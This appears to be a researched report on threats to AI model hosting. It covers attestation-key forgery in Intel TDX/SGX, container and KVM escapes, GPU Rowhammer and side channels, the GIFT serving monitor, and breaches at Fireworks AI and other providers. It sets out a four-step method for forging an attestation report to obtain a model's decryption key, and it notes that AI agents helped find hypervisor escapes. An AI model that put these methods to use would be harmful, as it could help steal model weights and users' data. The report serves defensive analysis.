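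Intel's attestation system has two signing stages. A protected program called the quoting enclave signs each report with an attestation key. A second program, the provisioning certification enclave, signs that key with a more permanent key, which Intel has certified as belonging to a genuine processor. Both are SGX programs, even when the report is about a TDX virtual machine.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the more permanent key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.

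Return to the developer that stores an encrypted 2-terabyte model and releases the key only to servers that pass attestation. Someone with a stolen Intel key and a copy of the encrypted file could proceed as follows:

1. They write a report describing an approved virtual machine with approved software. They have neither, but the measurements they need to copy are often known to everyone involved.
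2. They put their own public key in the report and sign it.
3. The verifier finds a valid signature from a trusted Intel processor, with the expected measurements.
4. The key service encrypts the weight key for the attacker, who unlocks the entire model on an ordinary computer.

An NVIDIA-based service would also require a report from the GPU. The driver checks that this report comes from the attached GPU, but the check is reliable only inside a confidential virtual machine, and an attacker who forges the TDX report isn't running one. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a chatbot interface and a programming tool without any protection. They did this on dstack, Phala's software for running containers under TDX.

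The TEE.fail researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip or read protected GPU memory, and the GPU's own defenses worked as designed. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article about the three interposer attacks, goes further and says TEE.fail defeats the protections of NVIDIA's confidential mode. That is accurate for a customer who relies on attestation to decide where to send data.

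Forging an attestation report does not require physical access to the targeted server, as reading its memory does. The attacker can extract a key from any trusted Intel processor, including one bought second-hand and attacked at home. Guards at the developer's datacenter don't prevent this if the developer's key service accepts every genuine, up-to-date processor.

A single compromised machine can also expose a key shared by many others. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million, gave the same master key to every computer that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking the protected program on one computer, without attacking attestation. An AI company that gives a thousand servers the same key to decrypt its model weights has this problem too, since an attacker needs to succeed on only one of them.

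### "Out of scope"

The chip makers accept that the attacks work but do not treat them as flaws to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position and declined to assign the earlier interposer attacks a number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It points to a 2021 paper in which its engineers explained the limits of server memory encryption, and adds that customers "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

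That is a fair defense against the charge that the companies hid the weakness. No security product covers every attack, and Intel had published this exclusion four years before WireTap. A processor that resisted every physical attack would also be slower and more expensive for customers who don't need that protection.

It doesn't answer customers' main complaint, which is that they bought confidential computing so that they would not have to trust the operator. The operator owns the building and can open any server in it. Chuang and colleagues found many applications that used TEEs to avoid trusting operators. Some of these applications let anyone join with a machine at any location. If the protection works only when the operator is honest, those applications have lost their reason for using it. Marketing has made the confusion worse, as with the "tamper-proof" claim that RAND repeated.

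How much this matters depends on who runs the server.

At a hyperscale cloud such as AWS, Google or Microsoft, the vendors' reply is mostly reasonable. An attacker would need to control the software on a particular server, then reach the machine in a guarded building, take it out of service and insert an interposer without being questioned. Large providers can give those powers to different employees. Confidential computing still protects customers from a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who never enters the building, and these are much more common threats. It does not protect them from the provider acting as a company, or from a government that can compel it. A customer must also ensure that its key service accepts only the provider's own machines, or an attacker can use a forged report from elsewhere without entering the building.

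Customers have the stronger argument when the GPU provider is small. The company may rent a few racks in someone else's building, and the same handful of people may hold both the administrator passwords and the keys to the cage. They could take a server offline under the pretext of maintenance without anyone outside knowing. The equipment for an attack costs a tiny fraction of what a developer spends on training a leading model. An attestation report alone should not reassure a developer that wouldn't give such a provider unencrypted weights. The developer also needs evidence about the building and the staff, which it had hoped not to have to trust.

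For a server in a hostile country, the physical attacks that vendors exclude from their threat models are the main threat. The government can seize the machine, order the operator to cooperate, and spend months attacking the chips with equipment far better than a second-hand logic analyzer. Checking the server's location would not prevent this, because it would only confirm that the server is in that country. A developer should assume that the state can obtain any model sent there, along with its users' prompts, and decide on that basis whether to send it.

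### Tying a report to a place

Since the chips cannot detect an interposer on their own memory, most of the new countermeasures try to establish who has custody of them. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions, both of which several blockchain projects were putting into practice:

- **Location checks** give the verifier evidence that the server is in a known, secure datacenter.
- **Processor allowlists** name the individual chips that may receive secrets. Intel's certificates belong to particular processors, so a key stolen from an unlisted chip is useless to a forger.

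*Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops the location approach for confidential virtual machines in datacenters. It links the processor's report to evidence from a second security chip, a TPM, that can identify the provider's machine, so a forger would have to defeat both. In *TEE Anchor*, an organization endorses the machines in its care, using a method that works across different makers' TEEs. Intel offers a simpler form, in which platform owners identify the certificates they hold to show which processors they control.

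These checks are very effective against an attacker with a second-hand processor at home, but much weaker against the operator. If the company that vouches for the server also wants to read its memory, the checks will pass because the endorsement is genuine and the server is where it should be. The customer does gain a named organization to hold responsible, rather than an unknown owner.

An allowlist also depends on each chip being uncompromised when it is added. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod pointed out that someone could extract a processor's key months or years before installation and use it later. Elod asked whether a physical audit and a locked enclosure could restore trust in such a chip, and had received no reply as of November 2025. A locked enclosure cannot protect a key that has already been extracted, but buying new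 processors through a controlled supply chain reduces the risk.

### Revoking keys and repairing memory

Intel can revoke the certificate of a compromised processor, and verifiers with a current revocation list will then reject its reports. But someone must first discover that the processor's key was stolen. WireTap and TEE.fail alter nothing in memory, and an operator who has attacked its own server is unlikely to report it. Revocation is therefore most useful after researchers publish a key or someone finds a forged report, and is of little use against a thief who avoids detection.

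Intel also has a process for restoring trust after a flaw, in which owners install an update, processors obtain new keys, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. This works well for software flaws but is much less effective against an interposer, because the attacker can extract the new key in the same way.

Beekman (2025) warned in *Act now* that, after changes to Intel's attestation service, a cloud provider could delay security updates for 12 months without customers being able to tell. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software and separately reported a possible replay attack to Intel. Customers can avoid some of the risk from delayed updates by setting a stricter policy in their own verifier.

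Intel says the memory integrity mode on its newer processors (fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6) gives additional protection against duplicate-address attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode can detect altered data, but it does not hide repeated ciphertexts, so it would not stop attacks that only read memory traffic, such as TEE.fail, which worked on fifth-generation Xeons.

Software can hide some of the repeats by mixing a new random value into a secret before each write to memory. AMD published guidance on such techniques in 2022. This is realistic for a small piece of code that handles signing keys, but much harder for a whole virtual machine, where the operating system and dozens of libraries all write secrets to memory in their own ways.

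The complete fix is to bring back a tweak that changes with every write, at a speed and size that servers can tolerate, which requires new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in current processors, and the researchers expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* also described waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

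Server makers could also keep interposers out by putting the host's memory inside the processor's package, as Nvidia does with the H100's GPU memory. Until they do, an Intel system's attestation keys remain exposed in the host's memory modules.

### Intel ends SGX

Intel announced on October 9, 2026, that it would discontinue SGX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Diamond Rapids will be the last generation of Xeon server processors to include it. Intel will support existing platforms into the early 2030s and focus on TDX.

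Intel's reported reasons for dropping SGX and keeping TDX are commercial and practical, rather than a response to WireTap and Battering RAM. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, a Russian-language news report, cites the work of adapting programs to SGX, which TDX largely avoids. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba already offer TDX in their clouds, and its spread was one of Intel's main arguments for the decision. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for cloud hosts by protecting whole virtual machines. The attacks also would not explain well why Intel kept TDX, since TEE.fail breaks both technologies.

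Moving from SGX to TDX does not protect customers from interposer attacks, as Phala discovered. Antipov notes that organizations using SGX to check specific software components will have to reconsider their security design.

The decision also affects TDX, because SGX programs currently sign its reports. They can continue to do so on existing servers and on Diamond Rapids. Processors without SGX will need another way to sign the reports. According to Antipov, Intel is improving TDX's attestation and adding post-quantum cryptography.

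In a redesign, Intel could keep the signing key out of main memory. AMD already signs its reports in a separate security processor inside the chip, which may be why TEE.fail did not yield an AMD attestation key. If Intel does something similar, an interposer on a future Xeon could no longer collect the key needed to forge reports. It could still collect other secrets from the virtual machine's memory, possibly including the key that decrypts a model's weights, unless Intel also changes how the processor encrypts that memory.

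## Adversarial tests of the separation between tenants

A malicious tenant doesn't need physical access to the server, as an interposer attack does. Anyone with an account and a payment card can get permission to run code on the machine. How much damage that code can do depends on what the tenants share. The table is ordered roughly from the most shared software to the least.

| Arrangement | What neighbors share | What one exploitable flaw can expose |
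|---|---|---|
| Users of one AI service | The program that serves the model, the model itself and GPU memory | Other users' prompts and answers |
| Containers | The host's operating system kernel | Every container on the server, and the host |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor, and the parts of the host that handle their disks and network traffic | Every ordinary virtual machine on the server, and the host |
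| Partitions of one GPU | The GPU's driver, its firmware and some of its circuits | Hints about a neighbor's work, or in the worst case its data |
| Whole servers | Nothing while they run, apart from networks | The next customer, through altered firmware |

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Linux's kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, though any one server uses only part of it. Providers use GPU partitions together with containers or virtual machines, so a tenant with a slice of a GPU depends on both boundaries.

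### Containers

Containers on the same machine share a kernel that enforces the separation between them, so an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass that separation. In May 2026 the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that together give an ordinary program root (full administrator rights) on most major versions of Linux. The forum post *Dirty Frag*, by a company that runs other people's code, explains that the exploit is so dangerous for containers because it overwrites the kernel's in-memory cache of recently used files, which the whole machine shares. The company tried the exploit on its own service with a deliberately unpatched kernel and reports that its isolation held. The company is vouching for its own product, but its argument about the shared cache doesn't depend on the test.

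After a similar flaw called Copy Fail, E2B, which sells sandboxes for AI agents, advises customers of container-based providers to ask whether the provider has patched every host, how long it was exposed, and whether one tenant could have written into another's cached files in the meantime. Customers can't answer these questions on their own.

AI servers have an additional weakness in the software that gives containers access to GPUs, which for most operators is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit runs with high privileges on the host as each customer-supplied container starts. In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-0132) that allowed files to change after the toolkit had checked them but before it used them. A malicious container could exploit this to reach the host's entire file system. NVIDIA's first fix could be bypassed (CVE-2025-23359), so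 the company released a second in February 2025.

Wiz disclosed another flaw in July 2025, CVE-2025-23266, which let a malicious container run its own code as root on the host. A three-line container definition was enough to exploit it. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. Some of those would have run only their owners' containers, which carries much less risk. If a provider ran several customers' containers on one GPU server, either flaw would have exposed all of those customers' models and data.

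That is three serious flaws in about ten months, in a component that nearly every containerized GPU service uses. A provider that rents GPUs to strangers should put a virtual machine around each customer's containers.

### Four virtual machine escapes in five months

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, the attacker has to find a flaw in something the host runs. Most Linux-based clouds use KVM, a hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. Between June and October 2026, researchers published four ways for a guest (the software inside a virtual machine) to attack a KVM host.

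| Name | Disclosed | Location of the flaw | What the guest needs | What the researcher demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | June | KVM on Arm processors | Root in the guest | Code running on the host, in a test setup |
| Januscape | July | KVM on Intel and AMD | Root, plus nested virtualization | Public version crashes the host; a private one runs code on it |
| Zapscape | August | KVM on Intel and AMD | Root, plus nested virtualization | Code running on an AMD host, in a test setup |
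| PwnEscape | October | The host's networking code | Code running in the guest | Host memory read in production; the rest in a laboratory |

Needing root access in the guest hardly hinders an attacker. Antipov (2026) points out in *Арендовал виртуалку*, a Russian-language news report on ITScape, that cloud customers usually have administrator rights in their own virtual machines. Needing nested virtualization, which lets a customer run further virtual machines inside a rented one, does limit an attacker because a provider can switch it off.

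ITScape is a race condition, a flaw that depends on two operations happening in an unexpected order. Kim describes it in *ITScape* as the first publicly known escape from KVM on Arm. It affects Linux code from April 2024 to June 2026 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The published demonstration would not work in a real cloud without changes, but Kim expects that an attacker who knows the cloud's software could adapt it without difficulty. Kim has withheld a version that works in practice.

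Arm matters for AI because NVIDIA's Grace, the host processor in the GB200 and GB300 racks, is an Arm design. An operator would have needed the fix if it used KVM to divide a rack among customers, but not if it gave the whole rack to one customer.

Januscape and Zapscape, which Kim also found, are both use-after-free flaws, in which the kernel keeps using memory after releasing it. Januscape had been in Linux for about 16 years. Its public demonstration crashes the host and every other customer's virtual machine on it, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. Google runs a standing reward program for KVM escapes. It paid the program's maximum for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

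Zapscape dates back to Linux 5.9, released in 2020. Kim reported it on July 11, and the Linux developers merged a fix on July 21. It was published on August 6, when the current stable version of Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, was still vulnerable, according to The Hacker News (2026). In the 16 days between the fix and publication, anyone who follows changes to Linux could see the corrected code, while many servers still ran the old code. Januscape had a similar gap, as its fix reached the main Linux code on June 19 and the stable versions on July 4.

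There is no sign that anyone used these flaws in a real attack. But one researcher found three of them in a hypervisor that Google and others pay people to examine, so there are probably more.

### A field test with a million-dollar prize pool

Vercel, a web hosting company, invited researchers to attack Vercel Sandbox, a live service that runs code from customers or AI agents. Each sandbox is a container inside its own small virtual machine. Firecracker, a deliberately minimal program that AWS developed, manages these virtual machines. Vercel relies on the virtual machine's boundary for security and treats the container as a convenience. It assumes that the attacker fully controls both the container and the virtual machine around it.

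Vercel (2026) ran the challenge from August 18 to September 1, 2026. It offered up to $1 million in total and up to $50,000 per report, and reserved the top reward for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Escaping the container into the surrounding virtual machine earned nothing. Researchers could also target the firewall, which runs on the host and limits where a sandbox can connect. They had to demonstrate each attack, since Vercel would not pay for code analysis alone.

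This contest is better evidence than a design review because outsiders with a financial motive attacked the real product. But it was short, and its top reward was a fifth of what Google pays for a KVM escape, so someone who already had such an escape might have preferred to sell it elsewhere. The lack of other critical reports is therefore only weak evidence that no other critical flaws exist.

The final tally had only one critical finding, from Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo says that Vercel's sandbox was hardened beyond normal industry standards and that the team could find no configuration mistakes. The flaw was in the host's Linux networking code, not in Firecracker or KVM. That code failed to check some information that arrives with a guest's outgoing packets. Those packets still have to pass through the host's ordinary kernel, even when the hypervisor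 is small and therefore easier to secure.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) separates what happened in production from what happened in the laboratory:

- **In production**, a guest in Vercel's live service read memory belonging to the host. Each packet could bring back about 32 bytes, for as long as the guest kept sending. According to Vercel, none of the researchers demonstrated access to customers' own data, such as files or passwords.
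- **In the laboratory**, two packets crashed a host and every sandbox on it. Yibelo also used the flaw to run code as root on a host. These machines belonged to the researchers, who had set them up to match Vercel's.

Early coverage blurred this distinction. In *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, Antipov (2026) wrote on October 5, before the technical details were public, that Vercel had confirmed a full escape to root on the host. Yibelo later said that the result was not a claim about any vendor's production systems. However, the two accounts may be closer than they sound, because Yibelo's second article, *Firecracker VM Escape*, reports reaching root on a host running Firecracker. The attacking virtual machine kept working normally, so an operator watching for crashes would not have noticed the attack.

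Thirty-two bytes is a tiny part of a model, but it is enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key. At an assumed rate of 100,000 packets a second, an attacker would need about five minutes to read a gigabyte and about a week to read the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples. An attacker could therefore use this kind of memory leak to steal the key or password that unlocks the weights much faster than the weights themselves, if they can find it among everything else in memory.

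The Linux developers rated PwnEscape 9.3. Their fix adds a check at five places in the networking code. Its author called the fix a "defence in depth measure" that leaves a fuller check for later. Vercel has warned other providers because almost every large cloud depends on the same part of Linux.

### Whether a confidential virtual machine would have helped

Confidential computing would probably have protected the victim's data. It is designed for cases where an attacker controls the host, as happens after an escape, so a protected neighbor's private memory should have stayed unreadable. The same would apply to the leak in Vercel's service. This is inferred from the design, because nobody appears to have tried PwnEscape against a neighbor protected in this way.

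The attacker could still have crashed the host or watched the tenant's traffic patterns. They could also have read the host's own memory, including any passwords the provider keeps there for its storage or management network.

A TEE protects the tenant whose virtual machine runs inside it, so putting the attacker's virtual machine in one does not protect the neighbors. When a provider offers confidential mode as a paid option, customers who decline it therefore still rely on the hypervisor and the host's kernel.

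### Data left behind in a shared accelerator

GPUs were originally designed for one user, and early versions did little to isolate programs from one another. Today an operator can share a GPU through time-slicing, in which several programs take turns on the whole chip, or through NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). MIG divides a large GPU in hardware into as many as seven parts, each with its own computing units and its own share of memory.

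LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let a program read data that the previous program had left in a GPU's memory. GPUs have small, fast working memories that a program fills during a calculation. Affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear this memory before the next program started. On one AMD card, an attacker could collect about 181 megabytes while a 7-billion-parameter model generated a single answer, enough to reconstruct the text closely.

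Trail of Bits did not find the LeftoverLocals flaw on the NVIDIA chips it tested, and the makers of the affected chips released or planned fixes. The flaw is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why every kind of memory on a chip, not only the main memory, must still be cleared whenever a new tenant takes over.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge. Reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in the next row and flip bits there. Researchers call this Rowhammer, and they have known since 2014 that it works on ordinary computer memory. It lets a program change data that it has no permission to touch.

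In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. They produced eight bit flips on an A6000, a workstation card that some clouds rent out. They then ran an attacking program and an image-recognition model on the same card and flipped one bit in the model's parameters, which in the worst case reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

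A single bit can do this because of how computers store fractions. The 16-bit format uses five bits for an exponent and subtracts 15 from it to get a power of two. The number 0.5 has the exponent 14, or 01110 in binary, because 2^(14−15) = 0.5. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, which is 30, and 2^(30−15) = 32,768. The parameter is now 65,536 times too large, and its effect dominates everything the model calculates afterwards.

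This attack damages a model without stealing it. It requires the attacker to share the GPU with the victim and get the victim's data placed next to its own, so a tenant with a GPU to itself is not exposed.

The main defense is error correction, in which the memory system stores extra check bits with each group of data. These usually let it repair one wrong bit and detect two. NVIDIA advised customers to turn error correction on. On the A6000, it slows AI inference by up to 10% and uses 3 of the 48 gigabytes of memory (6.25%). The Toronto team produced no flips on an A100, a datacenter GPU with a different type of memory. The H100 and later datacenter GPUs also have error correction inside the memory chips. This is reassuring for users of leading hardware, but a failed attempt on one A100 doesn't prove that such memory is immune.

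Three follow-ups in April 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used bit flips to change the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. This is far more dangerous than damaging a model, because a program without special privileges could then read and write other programs' data on the GPU, and go on to reach the host's memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only if the operator had left off the IOMMU, a hardware filter that limits which host memory a device can reach. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on, because it also exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver.

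All three targeted older cards with GDDR6 memory, so they provide little evidence about a B200. They matter for small providers that use cheaper workstation cards. Error correction stops single bit flips on those cards too, but it can fail if an attacker flips three or more bits in the same group.

### Side channels between jobs on the same hardware

Two jobs can also affect each other's speed, which an attacker can use to learn about a victim's job. If the victim's calculation pushes the attacker's data out of a shared cache, the attacker's next read of that data takes longer. Researchers showed in 2018 that a program on a shared GPU could use effects like this to estimate the size of a neural network's layers. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) extended the approach to a server with several GPUs, where the attacker's program ran on a different GPU from the victim's and monitored the cache of the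 victim's GPU over NVLink.

MIG gives each partition its own cache and memory, which removes many of these channels but not all. Another team reported in 2023 that partitions still shared a component that translates memory addresses, and used it to send messages between two partitions. The sender and receiver cooperated in that test, which is much easier than spying on a tenant who isn't cooperating.

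None of this work came close to copying a large model's weights. The attacks mostly reveal the model's structure or the type of job, which matters more to developers who keep their architecture secret than to those who publish it. Renting all of a server's GPUs is the simplest way to avoid the problem, and most developers of large models already do so for speed.

### Many users inside one program

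Users of a chatbot share more with each other than any of these tenants do. One program, such as vLLM, collects requests from many people and runs them through the model together. It also manages the KV cache, which holds each conversation's working data in GPU memory. Normally only this program's bookkeeping separates one user's conversation from another's, with no container or virtual machine between them.

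That bookkeeping failed in 2023, when a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*Here is a GIFT*, August 2026) count 146,000 lines of code and 31 publicly listed vulnerabilities in vLLM, and 2.4 million lines and 18 vulnerabilities in PyTorch. They also staged an attack in which they used a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to make the program answer everyone using the first user's cached data. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each introduced themselves, and both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

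No boundary between tenants would have stopped this, because the GPU did ordinary calculations on memory the program was allowed to use, but with the wrong person's data.

GIFT, their remedy, assumes that the serving program may be malicious and takes the readable data away from it. This is possible because the program on the host only decides what goes where, while the GPU does the work on the contents. A separate program of 5,600 lines, the monitor, runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software that controls the GPUs. A request goes through these steps:

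1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
2. The serving program receives the encrypted tokens, decides which requests to run together, and asks the monitor to run them.
3. The monitor decrypts each user's tokens, sends them to the GPU and records whose data each part of GPU memory now holds. If the serving program names the wrong owner, the decryption fails.
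4. Before every GPU calculation, the monitor checks which inputs will affect which outputs. It refuses to start one that would mix two users' data, or that reads memory without a recorded owner.
5. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key before returning it.

In the attack on Alice, the altered program would send a request to calculate Bob's answer from Alice's cache. The monitor would reject the request because the calculation would combine data from two owners.

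Tracking every number through a model would be much too slow, so Shi and colleagues worked out in advance how data moves through each type of GPU calculation. In one common step, each user's data fills one row of a table and no row affects another, so the monitor can record one owner per row instead of one per number. With 64 users and 4,096 numbers per row, the conventional method takes 7 × 64 × 4,096 = 1,835,008 tracking operations for this step, and GIFT takes 2 × 64 + 1 = 129. The host performs GIFT's operations while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

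A second version, GIFT-CC, puts the monitor in a confidential virtual machine and uses a GPU in confidential mode, so that users don't have to trust the host either. The tests of both versions used the serving programs vLLM and DistServe, with models of 13 to 72 billion parameters.

| Version and hardware | Compared with | Largest throughput loss, vLLM | Largest throughput loss, DistServe |
|---|---|---|---|
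| GIFT, eight A800s | The unmodified program | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC, one H100 | The unmodified program, normal mode | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC, one H100 | The unmodified program, confidential mode | 1.7% | 2.4% |

The loss reached 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Speculative decoding involves more transfers between host and GPU, and these are slow in confidential mode.

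These are small losses for a strong guarantee, but someone has to describe each new type of GPU calculation partly by hand. Shi and colleagues have done this for 29 families. If a GPU program's source code isn't available, the operator has to guess its behavior from samples, which weakens the guarantee.

GIFT's threat model also excludes side channels, including a well-known one in serving software. Many services cache the processed form of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, so that the reply begins sooner. If users share this cache, an attacker can send a guess and learn from the delay whether another user recently sent the same text. Stanford researchers tested commercial services in 2024 and detected caches shared between users at seven, including OpenAI.

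GIFT should close this channel as a side effect, because the serving program can't recognize matching prompts when each user's tokens are encrypted differently. The service would have to process the same opening text again for each user. Shi and colleagues don't list prompt reuse among the features they switched on, so a service that depends on it might slow down more than the table suggests. Keeping a separate prompt cache for each customer is a simpler remedy, but the service would still have to process the same text again for each customer.

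### What AI has done to the cost of an attack

Finding a way out of a virtual machine used to take scarce experts a long time, which is why Google's maximum reward is $250,000. AI has started to change this. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., April 2026) describes an escape from QEMU, a program that many clouds use alongside KVM. It is part of a series that paired leading AI models with human experts. Antipov describes a September experiment in which an AI agent found ways out of QEMU and KVM but could not complete an escape from Firecracker.

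PwnEscape broke out of a Firecracker setup a few weeks later. Yibelo's team found the underlying flaw within three days of taking up Vercel's challenge, though turning it into a full escape took longer. They used their own system, designed for long research projects, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning about the Linux source code. AI made the work faster, but it still needed experts to choose the questions, direct the search and check the results on real machines.

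Ordinary customers can't switch off the safeguards against misuse in commercial models, so a criminal is more likely to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Before the challenge, Vercel's technology chief had tested the sandbox with an open-weight model that had no safeguards. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for experiments and wrote a program to search for flaws automatically, but it didn't escape.

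Defenders can use the same models, and Vercel recommends that they scan their own code first. But their systems stay vulnerable until they install the published fixes. The fixes for Januscape and Zapscape were public for about two weeks before the stable releases or the announcement that prompted many operators to act. A team that can find an unknown flaw in three days can probably work out a known one from its published fix even faster, so a provider that runs unrelated customers on the same servers now has only days to install a kernel update.

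## Observed breaches at working AI providers

The best-documented breach of a working AI provider happened at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers and lets them train their own versions. The intruder logged in with Fireworks AI's own credentials and did not need an interposer or an escape from a virtual machine.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks noticed someone using its internal credentials without permission. In a bulletin three days later, the company said the intruder had accessed the settings of evaluation jobs, which test a model's performance, in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included API keys and tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or live requests.

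Fireworks, which had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an update a month later, on November 9. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete model weights".

The intruder did reach some model weights, but Fireworks has not made clear what "incomplete" means. It may mean part of a file, which could be useless, or a model still in training, which might work nearly as well as the finished one. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, translates the word as "unfinished". Fireworks mainly serves models that anyone can download, so the secret part of the weights was probably what customers had added through their own training.

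The other breach began on October 23 with a security incident at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the intruder used that incident to reach the machines and ran an unauthorized workload, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. The breach included tens of thousands of files, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

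Fireworks has not said how its internal credentials leaked. The published accounts also do not show whether the October 24 intruder broke into the machines from the host beneath them or used a stolen login.

Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that practices "LLMjacking", the theft and resale of access to AI models. In Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Google's incident responders describe victims who incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and up to $1 million in total. These thieves want working logins because an open model's weights are free but running the model costs money. The weights at Fireworks may therefore not have been their main target.

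### How the damage reached customers

Three well-known customers have traced breaches of their own data to Fireworks.

| Customer | What the intruder reached | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's license details, in cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks | At least 7,870 in three US states |
| Cursor, a maker of coding tools | Records of coding sessions, in storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks | Fewer than 0.05% of users |
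| Notion, a maker of office software | Transcripts of AI chats, which Fireworks sorted into categories for Notion | Fewer than 1% of workspaces |

The Uber total comes from Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) and covers only the states whose notices gave a number. The intruder read the drivers' data on October 7, a day after Fireworks noticed the misuse and two days before Uber heard about it. Uber's alerts did not fire because the intruder used valid credentials.

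The extent of the breach affecting Notion took six days to emerge. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first contacted the company on November 2 about a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected its systems anyway and deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the intruder might also have reached real customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed which data. Most of the affected transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

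Cursor suffered the longest chain of consequences, which the company describes in Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*:

1. The intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025.
2. A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. With these, the intruder got into some of the online services Cursor uses, and found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
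3. On October 29 the intruder used one of the stolen credentials to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. They stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

The key that started this could only read data, not change it. That restriction was little help once the data included other passwords.

Cursor says its incident started at Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

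None of the three customers reported that anyone had intercepted live requests, and Fireworks found no evidence of it. The intruder took copies that the companies had stored for training or analysis. Confidential computing would not have covered most of those copies.

### Two million baited prompts

Live prompts did leak elsewhere. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a field experiment by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained bait that security researchers call canary tokens: a unique web link and fake credentials, such as keys to an empty AWS account. Anyone who opened the link or tried a key must have read that prompt or a copy of it.

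*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers. The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. Real customers' prompts traveled alongside the bait, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

The largest theft involved about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to a single provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the thief got every request sent in those periods. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the thief was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems, before it reached a GPU. The thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched the empty account for stored passwords, and attempted to create keys for Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. That would fit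 the resale business that Fireworks described, though nothing published connects the two cases.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in, when individuals offering models at the lowest prices on an AI marketplace recorded what customers sent. One of them, using a home connection in France, copied passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention". Zero Data Retention means a provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Opening a link does not by itself prove the lab kept the prompt, since software could have opened the link during processing.

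Another case provides better evidence that a prompt was stored. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a baited prompt, someone posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai then opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

### What a used key proves about a provider

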